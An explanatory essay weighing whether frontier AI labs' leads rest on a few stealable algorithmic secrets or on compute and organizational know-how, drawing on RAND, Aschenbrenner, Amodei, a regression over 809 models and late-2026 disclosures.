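# Whether frontier AI leads rest on a few stealable secrets or on diffuse know-how

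## What a lead consists of and what a thief could take

Frontier language models are the most capable AI systems of the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. A developer's frontier lead is how far its best models are ahead of a rival's, measured in time or compute. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, used to train, test or run a model. Leads are currently months rather than years.

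Some observers attribute a lead in frontier AI to a few unpublished techniques, which a spy or a departing employee could take. Others attribute it to computing power, engineering skill and organization, which nobody can copy from a stolen file.

### How developers build a model

Developing a model begins with pretraining, in which a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, repeatedly predicts the next word across an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right words more probable. The final numbers are the model weights, and the file that holds them is, for practical purposes, the model. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, and treats most other methods as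 ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence. Developers track the progress of pretraining by the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text.

After pretraining, a model does little except continue text. If a user types that work has become overwhelming, the model may just continue the complaint. Microsoft AI (2026), in its account of building MAI-Thinking-1, notes that the early stages give a model broad knowledge but do not settle how it should behave, how it should work through long tasks, or how much computation it should use on an answer. Developers teach these things afterwards, mainly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn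 to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants in this second stage.

The developer then deploys the model by loading copies of the weights onto servers and using them to answer users' requests. Other techniques make this cheaper, such as quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision.

A lead takes compute, data, techniques and people. Compute is the easiest to price. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (Josh You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Downing (2026) reports from the company's stock-market filing that its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development and less than a third for serving customers (*Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes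 to R&D*).

The cost of a single training run can therefore mislead. DeepSeek's widely quoted $6 million covered one run of one model, while the company reportedly owned chips worth about $1 billion. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay arguing for keeping advanced chips from China, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains that developers use the extra chips to work out the ideas behind a model, and sometimes for larger models that are not ready or need a second attempt. Techniques make compute more productive, but developers also need compute to find those techniques.

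Data includes far more than text from the web. Developers filter and rewrite that text, add text written by other models, and buy or build practice tasks for reinforcement learning. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on various kinds of data. Practices vary by firm, and Microsoft AI kept all model-written text out of its pretraining. Choosing what to filter, mix or leave out is a technique, though the resulting dataset is not.

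### Weights, secrets and skill

A rival that wants to close a gap could go after the finished model, the method behind it, or the people who made it.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, points out that a thief with a frontier model's weight file can immediately run the model, adapt it and profit from it without doing any research. The thief does need chips to run it on. The file lacks most of what the thief would need to develop the next model. It reveals some of the techniques behind the current one, since the arrangement of the numbers shows how the network is built, but it contains no record of the failed experiments or of how the developer prepared the data. The stolen copy therefore becomes outdated as the original developer moves on.

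An algorithmic secret is an unpublished technique that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. It cannot answer questions or write code by itself, but its holder can apply it to successive generations of models and adapt it to different hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. A rival that obtained the core of this method before its publication would not have gained a usable model, but it could have greatly improved every language model it went on to train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out. A thief without them might still sell the recipe to a better-equipped party, or use it to close one particular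 gap.

Part of the staff's skill is tacit knowledge, which people have not written down and perhaps cannot. Another part belongs more to the firm than to anyone in it. Economists call this organizational capital, meaning the routines, tools, management and working relations that make staff more productive together than they would be separately. Skill lets a person or firm make a technique work under new conditions and find the next technique. A rival can acquire some of this skill by hiring, but an engineer who changes employer brings only their own tacit knowledge and leaves most of the organizational capital behind.

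A training recipe may exist at once as code on a server, as an internal document and as knowledge in the heads of the people who developed it. A thief could copy the code, steal the document or draw one of the developers into conversation, and might learn something different from each.

### Putting a number on technique

A technique's value is usually measured by its compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute a developer would need to reach the same result without it. In Amodei's example, a multiplier of 2 cuts the cost of a given level of coding ability from $10 million to $5 million. Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly finds such improvements, often small (about 1.2), sometimes medium (about 2), and occasionally very large (about 10).

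Researchers can measure a multiplier by experiment. *LeRoPE* (2026), a paper on a change to the way a network keeps track of word order, shows the procedure. One trains models of several sizes with the old method and with the new one, and draws a curve of loss against compute for each. One then picks a model trained the new way, reads off its loss, and finds the point on the old curve with the same loss. If C(new) is the compute that the new method used and C(old) is the compute at that matching point, then

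multiplier = C(old) / C(new).

The result depends on how closely the test models are spaced across the range of compute. If they are far apart, a straight line between them can overstate the gain, as the paper acknowledges. A multiplier based on pretraining loss also misses whatever a developer has learned about reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which Kaplan notes does not affect that loss.

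Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the compute multipliers of the techniques in use. Suppose laboratory A trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and has unpublished techniques with a combined multiplier of 3, which gives it an effective compute of 12 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Laboratory B trains with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and lacks those techniques. A's effective compute is six times B's, with a factor of two from compute and a factor of three from techniques.

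One can roughly convert such a factor into time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite growth of about threefold a year from better algorithms and about fivefold from larger training runs, or fifteenfold together. At that pace, B would need about eight months to make up a factor of six. This is only an illustration, since published estimates of the algorithmic part differ enormously. Epoch AI also points out that much of what is counted as algorithmic progress may be better data, and that some techniques are scale-dependent, so their multiplier is larger for a laboratory with more compute than for one with less.

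### What RAND counts as an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights", which is broader than "algorithmic secrets". They define it as new techniques, new methods and "design know-how" that make an AI system significantly better in some useful respect, such as efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. The term covers pretraining (network designs, ways of cleaning data), post-training and deployment. It excludes compute, weights and raw datasets. It also excludes public knowledge, unless a firm has built it into a proprietary implementation.

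They list six properties by which insights differ, four of which affect how hard an insight is to protect. The first is size. Someone can memorize a trick that fits into a few lines of pseudocode and walk out with it, whereas a custom training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Access is the number of people who need the insight to do their jobs, and the risk of a leak rises with that number. Medium is where the insight is held, such as in source code, a design document, a slide for management or an expert's head. Observability is the extent to which outsiders can infer the insight from the product. Anyone could see that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, had arrived, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

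An insight's value to a thief depends partly on how well it works across different models, hardware and tasks, and on how long it gives an advantage. That advantage can last weeks or years, depending on how soon something better replaces the insight or somebody else discovers it independently.

More valuable secrets do not appear to be easier to protect. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is a compact idea, and participants in RAND's expert workshop thought a similar idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

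The words "design know-how" are the part of the definition that matters most to the dispute about leads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include everything that could meaningfully speed up a third party's progress if obtained, and they name tacit knowledge as one medium that may hold an insight. The definition therefore covers both an equation on a whiteboard, which a visitor could photograph, and the judgment of a team that has trained five models in a row. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can obtain that judgment without hiring the team. Such a broad definition makes sense for a security manual, which has to consider every way something useful might get out. But because it covers both kinds of knowledge, RAND's warning that theft could "compress years of AI progress" does not favor either side, especially since the study does not try to estimate the effect of any particular theft.

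### Two views of a lead

On the first view, best known from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, a lead rests on a few secrets. Its proponents can point out that important ideas in this field have been short enough to explain in a conversation, and that a single multiplier of 10 lets its owner do for $100 million what costs a rival $1 billion. A competent rival that has chips would need only the idea, since it already has engineers able to use it. The laboratories behave as if they had something to hide. Pachocki writes that OpenAI thought carefully before publishing even its loss figures, because competitors could use them to tell where it stands. If this view is right, a lead that took years to build could be lost to theft in an afternoon, possibly without the victim noticing.

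On the second view, the lead comes from know-how spread across the whole organization. Frontier developers constantly find improvements, most of them small, and rivals find many of the same ones independently. Amodei expected American companies to match DeepSeek's savings in the normal course of their work, without copying them. A stolen technique therefore saves a rival some months of work on one component among many. The thief still has to make it work on different hardware, with different data and alongside techniques it wasn't designed for. The victim keeps its chips, staff and working habits, so it can continue to produce improvements. If this view is right, theft harms the victim but leaves most of its lead intact.

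Few people who worry about secrets think that compute is unimportant, and few who stress skill think that techniques are worthless. The two views are the ends of a scale, and a given lead can lie anywhere between them. Suppose laboratory B steals all of laboratory A's unpublished techniques. If they work as well at B as they did at A, A's lead shrinks from a factor of 6 to a factor of 2, or about three months at the pace assumed above, and the remaining gap is due to compute. But if B's engineers, who lack the experience of A's, get a multiplier of only 1.5 from techniques that are worth 3 to A, then A is still ahead by a factor of 4, or about six months. In that case, A's original lead consisted of a factor of 2 in compute, 2 in skill and 1.5 in secrets that a thief could use.

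## The argument that a few secrets carry the lead

The fullest case for the first view comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, he argued that American laboratories were about to make the discoveries that would decide the contest with China, and that they guarded them no better than an ordinary start-up guards its software. His reasoning comes down to five premises:

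1. Better techniques cut the compute needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold.
2. The leading laboratories have stopped publishing these techniques, so the gains no longer spread to everyone.
3. Developers are running out of text to train on, and only new techniques will get them past this "data wall".
4. Many of the key techniques are short enough to explain in a conversation.
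5. Only dozens of people at a laboratory need the details of any one breakthrough, so a determined laboratory could protect it.

Aschenbrenner concludes that the secrets could easily be worth as much to China as making its computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. By comparison, he thinks American export controls on chips raise Chinese laboratories' compute costs perhaps threefold. He also fears the theft of model weights, especially those of a future model that could do AI research by itself, but in 2024 he considered protecting the secrets more urgent.

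Aschenbrenner bases the first premise on two long trends, described in his opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*. In image recognition, the compute needed for a given accuracy fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI estimated a similar rate for language models up to 2023, with wider error bars. Aschenbrenner also added up the publicly known gains between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and got a total of 10- to 100-fold over the four years. The low end of that range is only about 1.8-fold a year. However, his yearly figure leaves out what he calls "unhobbling", improvements such as step-by-step reasoning and tool use that make an already trained model more useful.

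The second premise explains why he expected the future to differ from the past. Until about 2022, developers published most of their important methods, and any company with enough money could build a good model from them. Developers then stopped publishing, so he expected the gaps in capability between laboratories and between countries to widen, and open models to have a much harder time competing.

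As for the data wall, Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, contains about 30 trillion without duplicates. Repeating the same text helps for a while, but research that Aschenbrenner cites found almost no further benefit after 16 passes. He hoped for a language-model equivalent of AlphaGo's second stage of training. AlphaGo first learned Go by imitating human experts, then surpassed them by playing millions of games against itself. He argued that a country without such a method would be stuck, however many chips it had.

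### How long a large advantage takes to build

Suppose that a developer's techniques improve by a factor g each year and that its rival's do not improve at all. The time needed to build up an advantage of size M is then

t = log M / log g.

At Aschenbrenner's rate of threefold a year, a tenfold advantage takes about two years and a hundredfold advantage about four. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (March 2025), Amodei estimated that the cost of a given level of intelligence falls about fourfold a year. A sixfold rate would allow generously for unhobbling.

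| Yearly gain | Basis | Years to 10x | Years to 100x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8x | Low end of Aschenbrenner's count, GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 3x | Aschenbrenner's long-run trend | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 4x | Amodei's 2025 estimate | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 6x | Trend doubled to allow for unhobbling | 1.3 | 2.6 |

The claim therefore needs a lead of years, which Aschenbrenner assumed. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that "a few years of lead" would amount to a cluster 10 to 100 times bigger. With a lead of six months, the unpublished techniques would amount to a cluster only 1.7 times bigger at the threefold rate, or 2.4 times at the sixfold rate. The techniques would still be well worth stealing, but either gain is smaller than the effect he attributes to export controls.

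There was little public sign in 2024 of a hidden lead of several years. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), a critique of the essay, notes that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, admitted that the company's internal models were not far ahead of what the public could use for free.

The formula also assumes that the rival makes no progress. If the rival's own techniques improve twofold a year and the leader's improve threefold, the gap grows by a factor of only 1.5 a year, and a tenfold advantage takes 5.7 years to build.

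A single exceptional discovery could create the advantage much faster. If developers have hit the data wall, meaning they have run out of text and extra compute no longer produces a better model, then no number of additional chips can replace the technique that gets past it. Any compute multiplier would understate that technique's value.

An advantage built up over several years probably consists of many techniques, and nobody could pass on more than a few of them in an hour's conversation, but someone might be able to explain an exceptional discovery in that time. So the claim that a *few* secrets account for the lead depends mainly on the third premise.

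### Easy to tell, hard to find

Patel pressed Aschenbrenner on whether such a discovery could be both simple and exclusive. He asked why Chinese researchers would struggle to work out an idea that fits on the back of a napkin, and whether a thief would need to hire the researcher if finding it takes rare intuition.

Aschenbrenner answered by dividing the knowledge into three layers. The top layer is the basic approach, such as predicting the next word across the whole internet, which takes a minute to explain. The middle layer is the many details that decide whether the approach works. The bottom layer is the engineering of very large training runs. He accepted that this layer is "a little bit more like tacit knowledge", but he called it "schlep", or tedious work, and expected China to manage it. Patel then asked why China could work out the engineering but not the new method. Aschenbrenner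 said he did not know, and turned to the story of wartime graphite.

A short idea can be very expensive to find, because researchers may have to test a hundred plausible ideas at scale before one works. A thief who learns which one worked can skip the other 99 tests. But secrecy then protects the leader only until a rival finds the idea through its own search, which can be more efficient once a product on the market has shown that some solution exists.

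Patel also objected that inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time, so the gap might be short. Aschenbrenner replied that a gap of two years would be decisive, and then that even six months or a year would be, since AI systems doing research could turn a short lead into a huge one. This may be a good reason to protect a short lead, but it does not support the estimate of 10 to 100 times more compute, which requires a long lead.

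### The comparison with trading firms

Aschenbrenner cites quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street, which use mathematical models to find mispriced securities, as examples of companies that keep secrets well. People in the business told him that in an hour they could tell a competitor enough to destroy their firm's alpha, the profit it makes beyond ordinary market returns. Yet he notes that these firms often keep their advantage for many years.

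Two months before the essay appeared, Jane Street had sued the hedge fund Millennium and two of its own former traders, accusing them of taking a secret of this kind. The strategy involved options in India and had earned Jane Street $1 billion in 2023, according to Claims Journal (2024). BNN Bloomberg reported that the traders credited the business to their experience and expertise, not to secret "algorithms or automated signals". Jane Street's lawyers countered that if the strategies had been well known, other traders at Millennium would already have been using them (Bloomberg Law, *Jane Street Says Ex-Trader Mocked Millennium Before Joining*, 2024). The judge refused to stop the defendants from using the strategy, and the two sides settled in December 2024 on undisclosed terms, leaving open whether the traders had taken a secret or only their own skill.

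Their departure did not obviously ruin Jane Street's business either. Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium* (2024) reported that, according to a motion by the defendants, Jane Street's India options team had record results in the months after the two men left. The defendants had an interest in saying so, and a growing market could have masked a loss.

A trading firm is also more likely than an AI laboratory to notice that its secrets have leaked. When a competitor trades on the same mispricing, the mispricing shrinks, and the original firm can see its profits fall. A stolen training technique still works just as well for the laboratory that invented it, which loses only its advantage over the thief and may never notice. Laboratories therefore have less immediate reason than trading firms to tighten security. Aschenbrenner himself thinks that trading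 firms' methods would be good enough only against ordinary commercial espionage, not against the full effort of a state.

### Fermi's unpublished measurement

The graphite story is about moderators, materials that slow neutrons in a nuclear reactor so that they are more likely to split uranium atoms. A moderator must not absorb too many neutrons. As Aschenbrenner tells it, drawing on Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, the physicist Enrico Fermi found in 1940 that graphite looked suitable, and his colleague Leo Szilard pressed him to keep the result secret. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe made a faulty measurement and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. With no published figure to correct him, the German project chose heavy water instead, and Aschenbrenner believes that this error doomed the project.

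Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reconstruct the episode from wartime reports in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* and reach a different conclusion. Bothe put the absorption of pure carbon, a measure of how likely a nucleus is to capture a neutron, at 7.5 millibarns. This was just under 7.8, the highest workable value according to an earlier German calculation. Fermi's unpublished figure was 3.0, close to the modern value, although Park and colleagues think errors in his experiment largely produced it. Werner Heisenberg had predicted 3.0 from theory before Bothe began, so German physicists already had the right number.

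The Germans also learned that Bothe's graphite sample was impure. In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle reported that it contained traces of boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons. In its February 1942 review, the German army acknowledged the impurity but still rejected graphite because it thought making purer carbon was practically impossible. Siemens had made Germany's best graphite from American petroleum coke, but those imports had ended in January 1940. By then coke of any kind was very scarce because the steel industry needed it.

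American physicists had nearly given up on graphite as well. Park and colleagues show that in January 1941 Fermi got the same puzzling results as Bothe when he burned graphite and tested the ash. The Americans found a solution through a supplier. In the winter of 1941–42 two physicists visited the Speer company in Pennsylvania, which had discovered that coke from the nearby Kendall Oil Company contained unusually little boron. A test with the new graphite in May 1942 almost reached a self-sustaining reaction. The government then gave graphite its highest production priority, and another manufacturer raised its furnace temperatures to drive off more impurities. Fermi's reactor ran in December.

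Publishing Fermi's figure would have given the Germans an early reason to doubt Bothe, and they might have looked harder for pure carbon in 1940. But they had such a reason within months and could not act on it. By 1942 the most useful secret the Americans had was arguably only the name of an oil company. Germany was at war with the United States and could not buy the company's coke, so the name would have been of no use to it.

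Germany's failure to build a bomb is also weak evidence that secrecy works in general. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, points out that the Germans might have known something about the Allied project but not believed it, or not passed it to the right people.

### Later statements of the view

In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that many of his industry's techniques were "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding. Because he heads a frontier developer, his statement is good evidence for the fourth premise, that some valuable techniques are very short.

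Amodei's claim is weaker evidence of how large an advantage each secret gives. If a training program costs $1 billion with a technique and would cost $1.1 billion without it, the technique is worth $100 million but has a compute multiplier of only 1.1. At Anthropic's current level of spending, an even smaller improvement would be worth as much. Amodei also called export controls on chips the most important policy for American national security, whereas Aschenbrenner considered the secrets "a much bigger deal". So Amodei agrees with Aschenbrenner about the danger of theft without agreeing that secrets matter more than compute.

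*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) was published a month later as a supplement on theft to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. It defines good protection of secrets as the ability to stop a thief from taking more than one kilobyte of the ten most important kilobytes that a company produces each month. One kilobyte is about 170 words. Dean compares this with a model's weights, which take up roughly two terabytes. That is two billion times as much, though he gives the ratio as about a million. He also estimates that around 1,000 employees at the leading American company had broad access to these insights and could probably reproduce them from memory, rising to about 2,000 in 2026. Using the number of spies in the Manhattan Project as a rough guide, he assumes that up to 1 percent of these employees are leaking to China, which would be up to 20 people at the 2026 figure.

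These numbers fit badly with the fifth premise. Aschenbrenner counted dozens of people who *need* the details of one breakthrough, but conceded that thousands had access to the most important secrets. Dean expects that even a severe lockdown in 2027, with AI doing much of the research, would leave 100 to 200 people with access. The two estimates are compatible if a company has several important breakthroughs at a time, each needed by a different few dozen people, but the company would then have to protect every group.

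Dean's ten kilobytes are part of a definition, and he does not show that most of a month's progress would fit into them. He also treats secrets as renewed every month, so a single theft would soon lose much of its value and a thief would need a source who keeps reporting. Even in the scenario, written by people who worry about poor protection of secrets, that weakness alone does not close the gap with China. American companies protect their secrets poorly through 2026, yet China stays about six months behind until it steals a model's weights in early 2027.

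The most alarming claims came in the same month from Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab, and that until the labs are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose". Insiders told them that states regularly stole the weights of leading models, and one researcher described a running joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI lab because of all the spying.

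The interviews are anonymous and the text contains redactions, so outsiders cannot check the central claims. Those claims are also about access to secrets, which does not show that China used them. If China had continuous access to everything, and stolen techniques were enough, its developers should have caught up, but they remained some months behind. Either the access was less complete than Harris and Harris believe, or the developers lacked something else, such as chips or the skill to use the stolen techniques. Harris and Harris themselves describe Chinese laboratories as genuine contenders "even absent espionage".

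Other writers have built on this report. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) relies heavily on it to propose that the government treat the most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. Such articles show that the view has spread, but they add no independent evidence of theft.

### The forecast of a leak

Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would develop the key breakthroughs and leak them to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026.

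He was right that a breakthrough would come. Kannegieter had objected that the essay offered only faith that researchers would get past the data wall, but they soon did. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that reasoning models, which train partly on their own thoughts, had greatly reduced the need for new data. OpenAI had introduced them within the previous six months, and other companies, including Anthropic, already had their own. So at least among American companies, the discovery that was supposed to separate the laboratories gave the first one to make it a lead of months.

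China obtained the capability too. *Red Lines*, a June 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, finds that at least seven Chinese developers now produce systems with formidable abilities in reasoning, coding and other areas, and release them with open weights. Aschenbrenner had expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and open models to fall behind.

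The small gap is consistent with his argument, because he also wrote that a failure to protect secrets was the most likely way for China to stay competitive. China may have kept up because the secrets leaked, as his account implies, or because its researchers made the same discoveries or learned from published work. Amodei gave some support to the second explanation when he said that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as the American leaders.

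Nobody appears to have publicly documented a case in which a key training technique was stolen from an American frontier lab and reached a Chinese one during those two years. The theft that Aschenbrenner cites took place in 2022 and 2023, before his forecast. A Google engineer pasted company code into a notes application and exported it as PDF files.

This silence is weak evidence against him. A successful spy leaves few traces, companies have commercial reasons not to announce a theft, and governments classify what their counterintelligence services learn. A developer that received a stolen technique could publish it as its own work, and outsiders would have trouble telling it from an independent discovery. Even if a theft were proven, establishing how many months it had saved would require the recipient's internal records of what its researchers had already tried when the stolen material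 arrived.

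## How much of the gap between labs is technique and how much is compute

Outsiders have no such records, but they can compare models' performance with the compute used to train them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and found that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. That figure concerns why the best models score well, so it doesn't by itself settle the dispute over why one laboratory is ahead of another.

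### A regression on 809 models

Mertens and colleagues measure performance by a model's score, corrected for random guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. They calculate training compute as c = 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it trained on. For 16 of the models, including important closed ones, they had to use an outsider's estimates of N and D.

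If y is a model's score as a fraction, their equation is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε.

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is zero at 50 percent. It allows for the way scores flatten out near the top and bottom of the scale. On the right, β₀ is a constant, and the other terms are possible reasons for a high score:

- β log₁₀(c) is the effect of compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate β at 0.79, so ten times more compute would lift a model from 50 percent to about 69 percent.
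- δ is shared progress, the gain from coming out later with the same compute. It takes one value for each of three periods, and it rose by 0.69 between the earliest and the latest.
- ν is the company effect. It captures how much better a developer's models do than those of small developers with the same compute in the same period.
- ε is the model effect, which is whatever remains.

Dividing an effect by β converts it into a compute multiplier, M = 10^(effect/β). The multiplier for shared progress is 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, over roughly a year and a half. That is about 3.5-fold a year, close to the threefold trend Aschenbrenner used. As multipliers, the company effects range from 2.3 for DeepSeek to about 61 for Microsoft and Nvidia.

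The effects of compute and company overlap, because the companies with the best techniques may also train the largest models. If compute enters the equation first, some of the variation that company effects would otherwise explain is attributed to compute. A Shapley decomposition addresses this by adding compute, period and company in all six possible orders and averaging their contributions. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 percent of the variation in scores, company effects explain 14 percent, and almost half remains unexplained. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at major developers and separated large models from small ones, so that compute varied less, company effects explained up to 34 percent.

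Efficiency also varies so much within a company that a model's developer is a poor guide to its efficiency. Even after adjusting for compute and release date, models at the 90th percentile turn compute into test scores 41 times more efficiently than models at the 10th percentile from the same developer. On a test of hard mathematics problems, the gap is 186-fold, probably in part because developers focus some models on mathematics and others on different tasks.

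### Why the best models improved

The figure of 80 to 90 percent comes from applying the equation to the highest-scoring model of each period. In the earliest period this was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with 30.2 percent, and in the latest it was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6 percent. Compute's share of the top model's performance rose from 77 percent to 88 percent. The improvement breaks down as follows:

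| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Company effect | +0.3 |
| Model effect | −1.3 |
| Total (components are rounded) | +2.5 |

Compute alone would have produced a larger gain, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute.

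The result depends heavily on which two models are compared. GPT-4.5 supposedly used about 5,000 times more compute than Llama 2 70B, which came out only 19 months earlier. But Llama 2 70B was not really at the frontier, since OpenAI had released the far stronger GPT-4 four months before it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a figure of about fivefold annual growth in the compute of the largest training runs, or about 13-fold in 19 months. That increase would add only 0.9 to the log-odds, compared with 0.7 from shared progress. On this rough calculation, technique contributed almost as much as compute to progress at the real frontier.

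Technique matters more below the frontier, even by the study's own figures. The major developers cut the compute needed to score 15 percent by a factor of 50, and shared progress and company effects contributed about equally to that reduction.

### Why one lab is ahead of another

To compare laboratories A and B at the same date, one can subtract B's equation from A's:

gap = β log₁₀(c_A / c_B) + (ν_A − ν_B) + (ε_A − ε_B).

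Progress that both laboratories share does not contribute to the gap between them. Compute's contribution depends on the ratio between the two laboratories' compute, which may be quite small, rather than on compute growth over several years. In the earlier example, A had twice B's compute and techniques with a multiplier of 3. Compute adds 0.24 to the gap in log-odds and technique adds 0.38, so technique makes up about 60 percent of the gap. This could be true even if both laboratories owe nearly all their improvement since 2022 to compute.

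The gaps between leading developers are small compared with the progress they have all made. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, while the frontier advanced by 0.55 units a year, so the range between them equaled about four months of progress.

The company effects measure a gap like this more closely than the 80 to 90 percent figure does, but they are very imprecise for the laboratories that matter most. OpenAI's estimated multiplier over small developers is about 10, with a 95 percent range from 0.2 to about 550. The estimates also depend heavily on which models are included. The next table converts the study's coefficients into efficiency relative to DeepSeek, first with all 809 models and then with only the 61 larger models from major developers.

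| Developer | All models | Larger models only |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.6x | 4.2x |
| Anthropic | 3.8x | 2.4x |
| xAI | 5.9x | 7.0x |
| Google | 2.7x | 1.1x |
| Meta | 2.1x | 0.14x |
| Microsoft | 27x | 1.3x |

Microsoft's advantage almost disappears among larger models, and Meta falls from twice DeepSeek's efficiency to a seventh of it. xAI's high ranking is also doubtful. A comment on the LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* describes xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as models widely believed to have made up for poor efficiency with a lot of compute. If so, xAI matched its rivals in capability but trailed them in technique, and outsiders who looked only at test scores would have missed the difference.

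### What a company effect contains

Mertens and colleagues use the term "secret sauce" for everything that makes a developer consistently efficient, including its fine-tuning strategies, high-quality datasets, teacher models and engineering excellence. Even a precise estimate of the company effect would therefore not measure secrets alone. A thief could copy a fine-tuning recipe in minutes, but engineering excellence may depend on the organization itself.

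Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, also makes it hard to separate technique from compute. The formula 6 × N × D counts the compute used to train the small model but leaves out the compute used for the teacher. The small model's quality can then seem to come from better technique when it partly reflects that earlier compute.

The company effect can also miss a valuable secret, because each company gets a single value for the whole period. A discovery late in 2024 would mostly appear in the model effects of the company's later releases. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the unexplained part includes such innovations, along with specialization, experimentation and luck in training. The share of the variation due to stealable techniques could therefore be smaller or larger than the 14 to 34 percent that company effects explain.

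### The disclosures of late 2026

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, but he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally assumed more, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

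In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) says the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in the same thread that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

Kaplan's claim is about growth over time, so it has the same limitation as the 80 to 90 percent figure. If every lab had made the same algorithmic progress, none of it would put Anthropic ahead. McCandlish did address the gap, saying that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, which would be a positive company effect. But this is the company's own assessment, and McCandlish conceded that it cannot see its peers' training data.

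OpenAI's disclosure on pretraining, which Pachocki published in November, gives the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on one sample of OpenAI's own code that none of them had seen in training. The loss is measured as log-perplexity, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and newer models have gone below 0.8, according to overfeed.news's summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

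*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organization METR, fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

Loss can fall faster for reasons other than better technique. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and that, once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a stock of unused compute within a few months. The published figures do not include the compute used for each model, so they cannot separate these causes.

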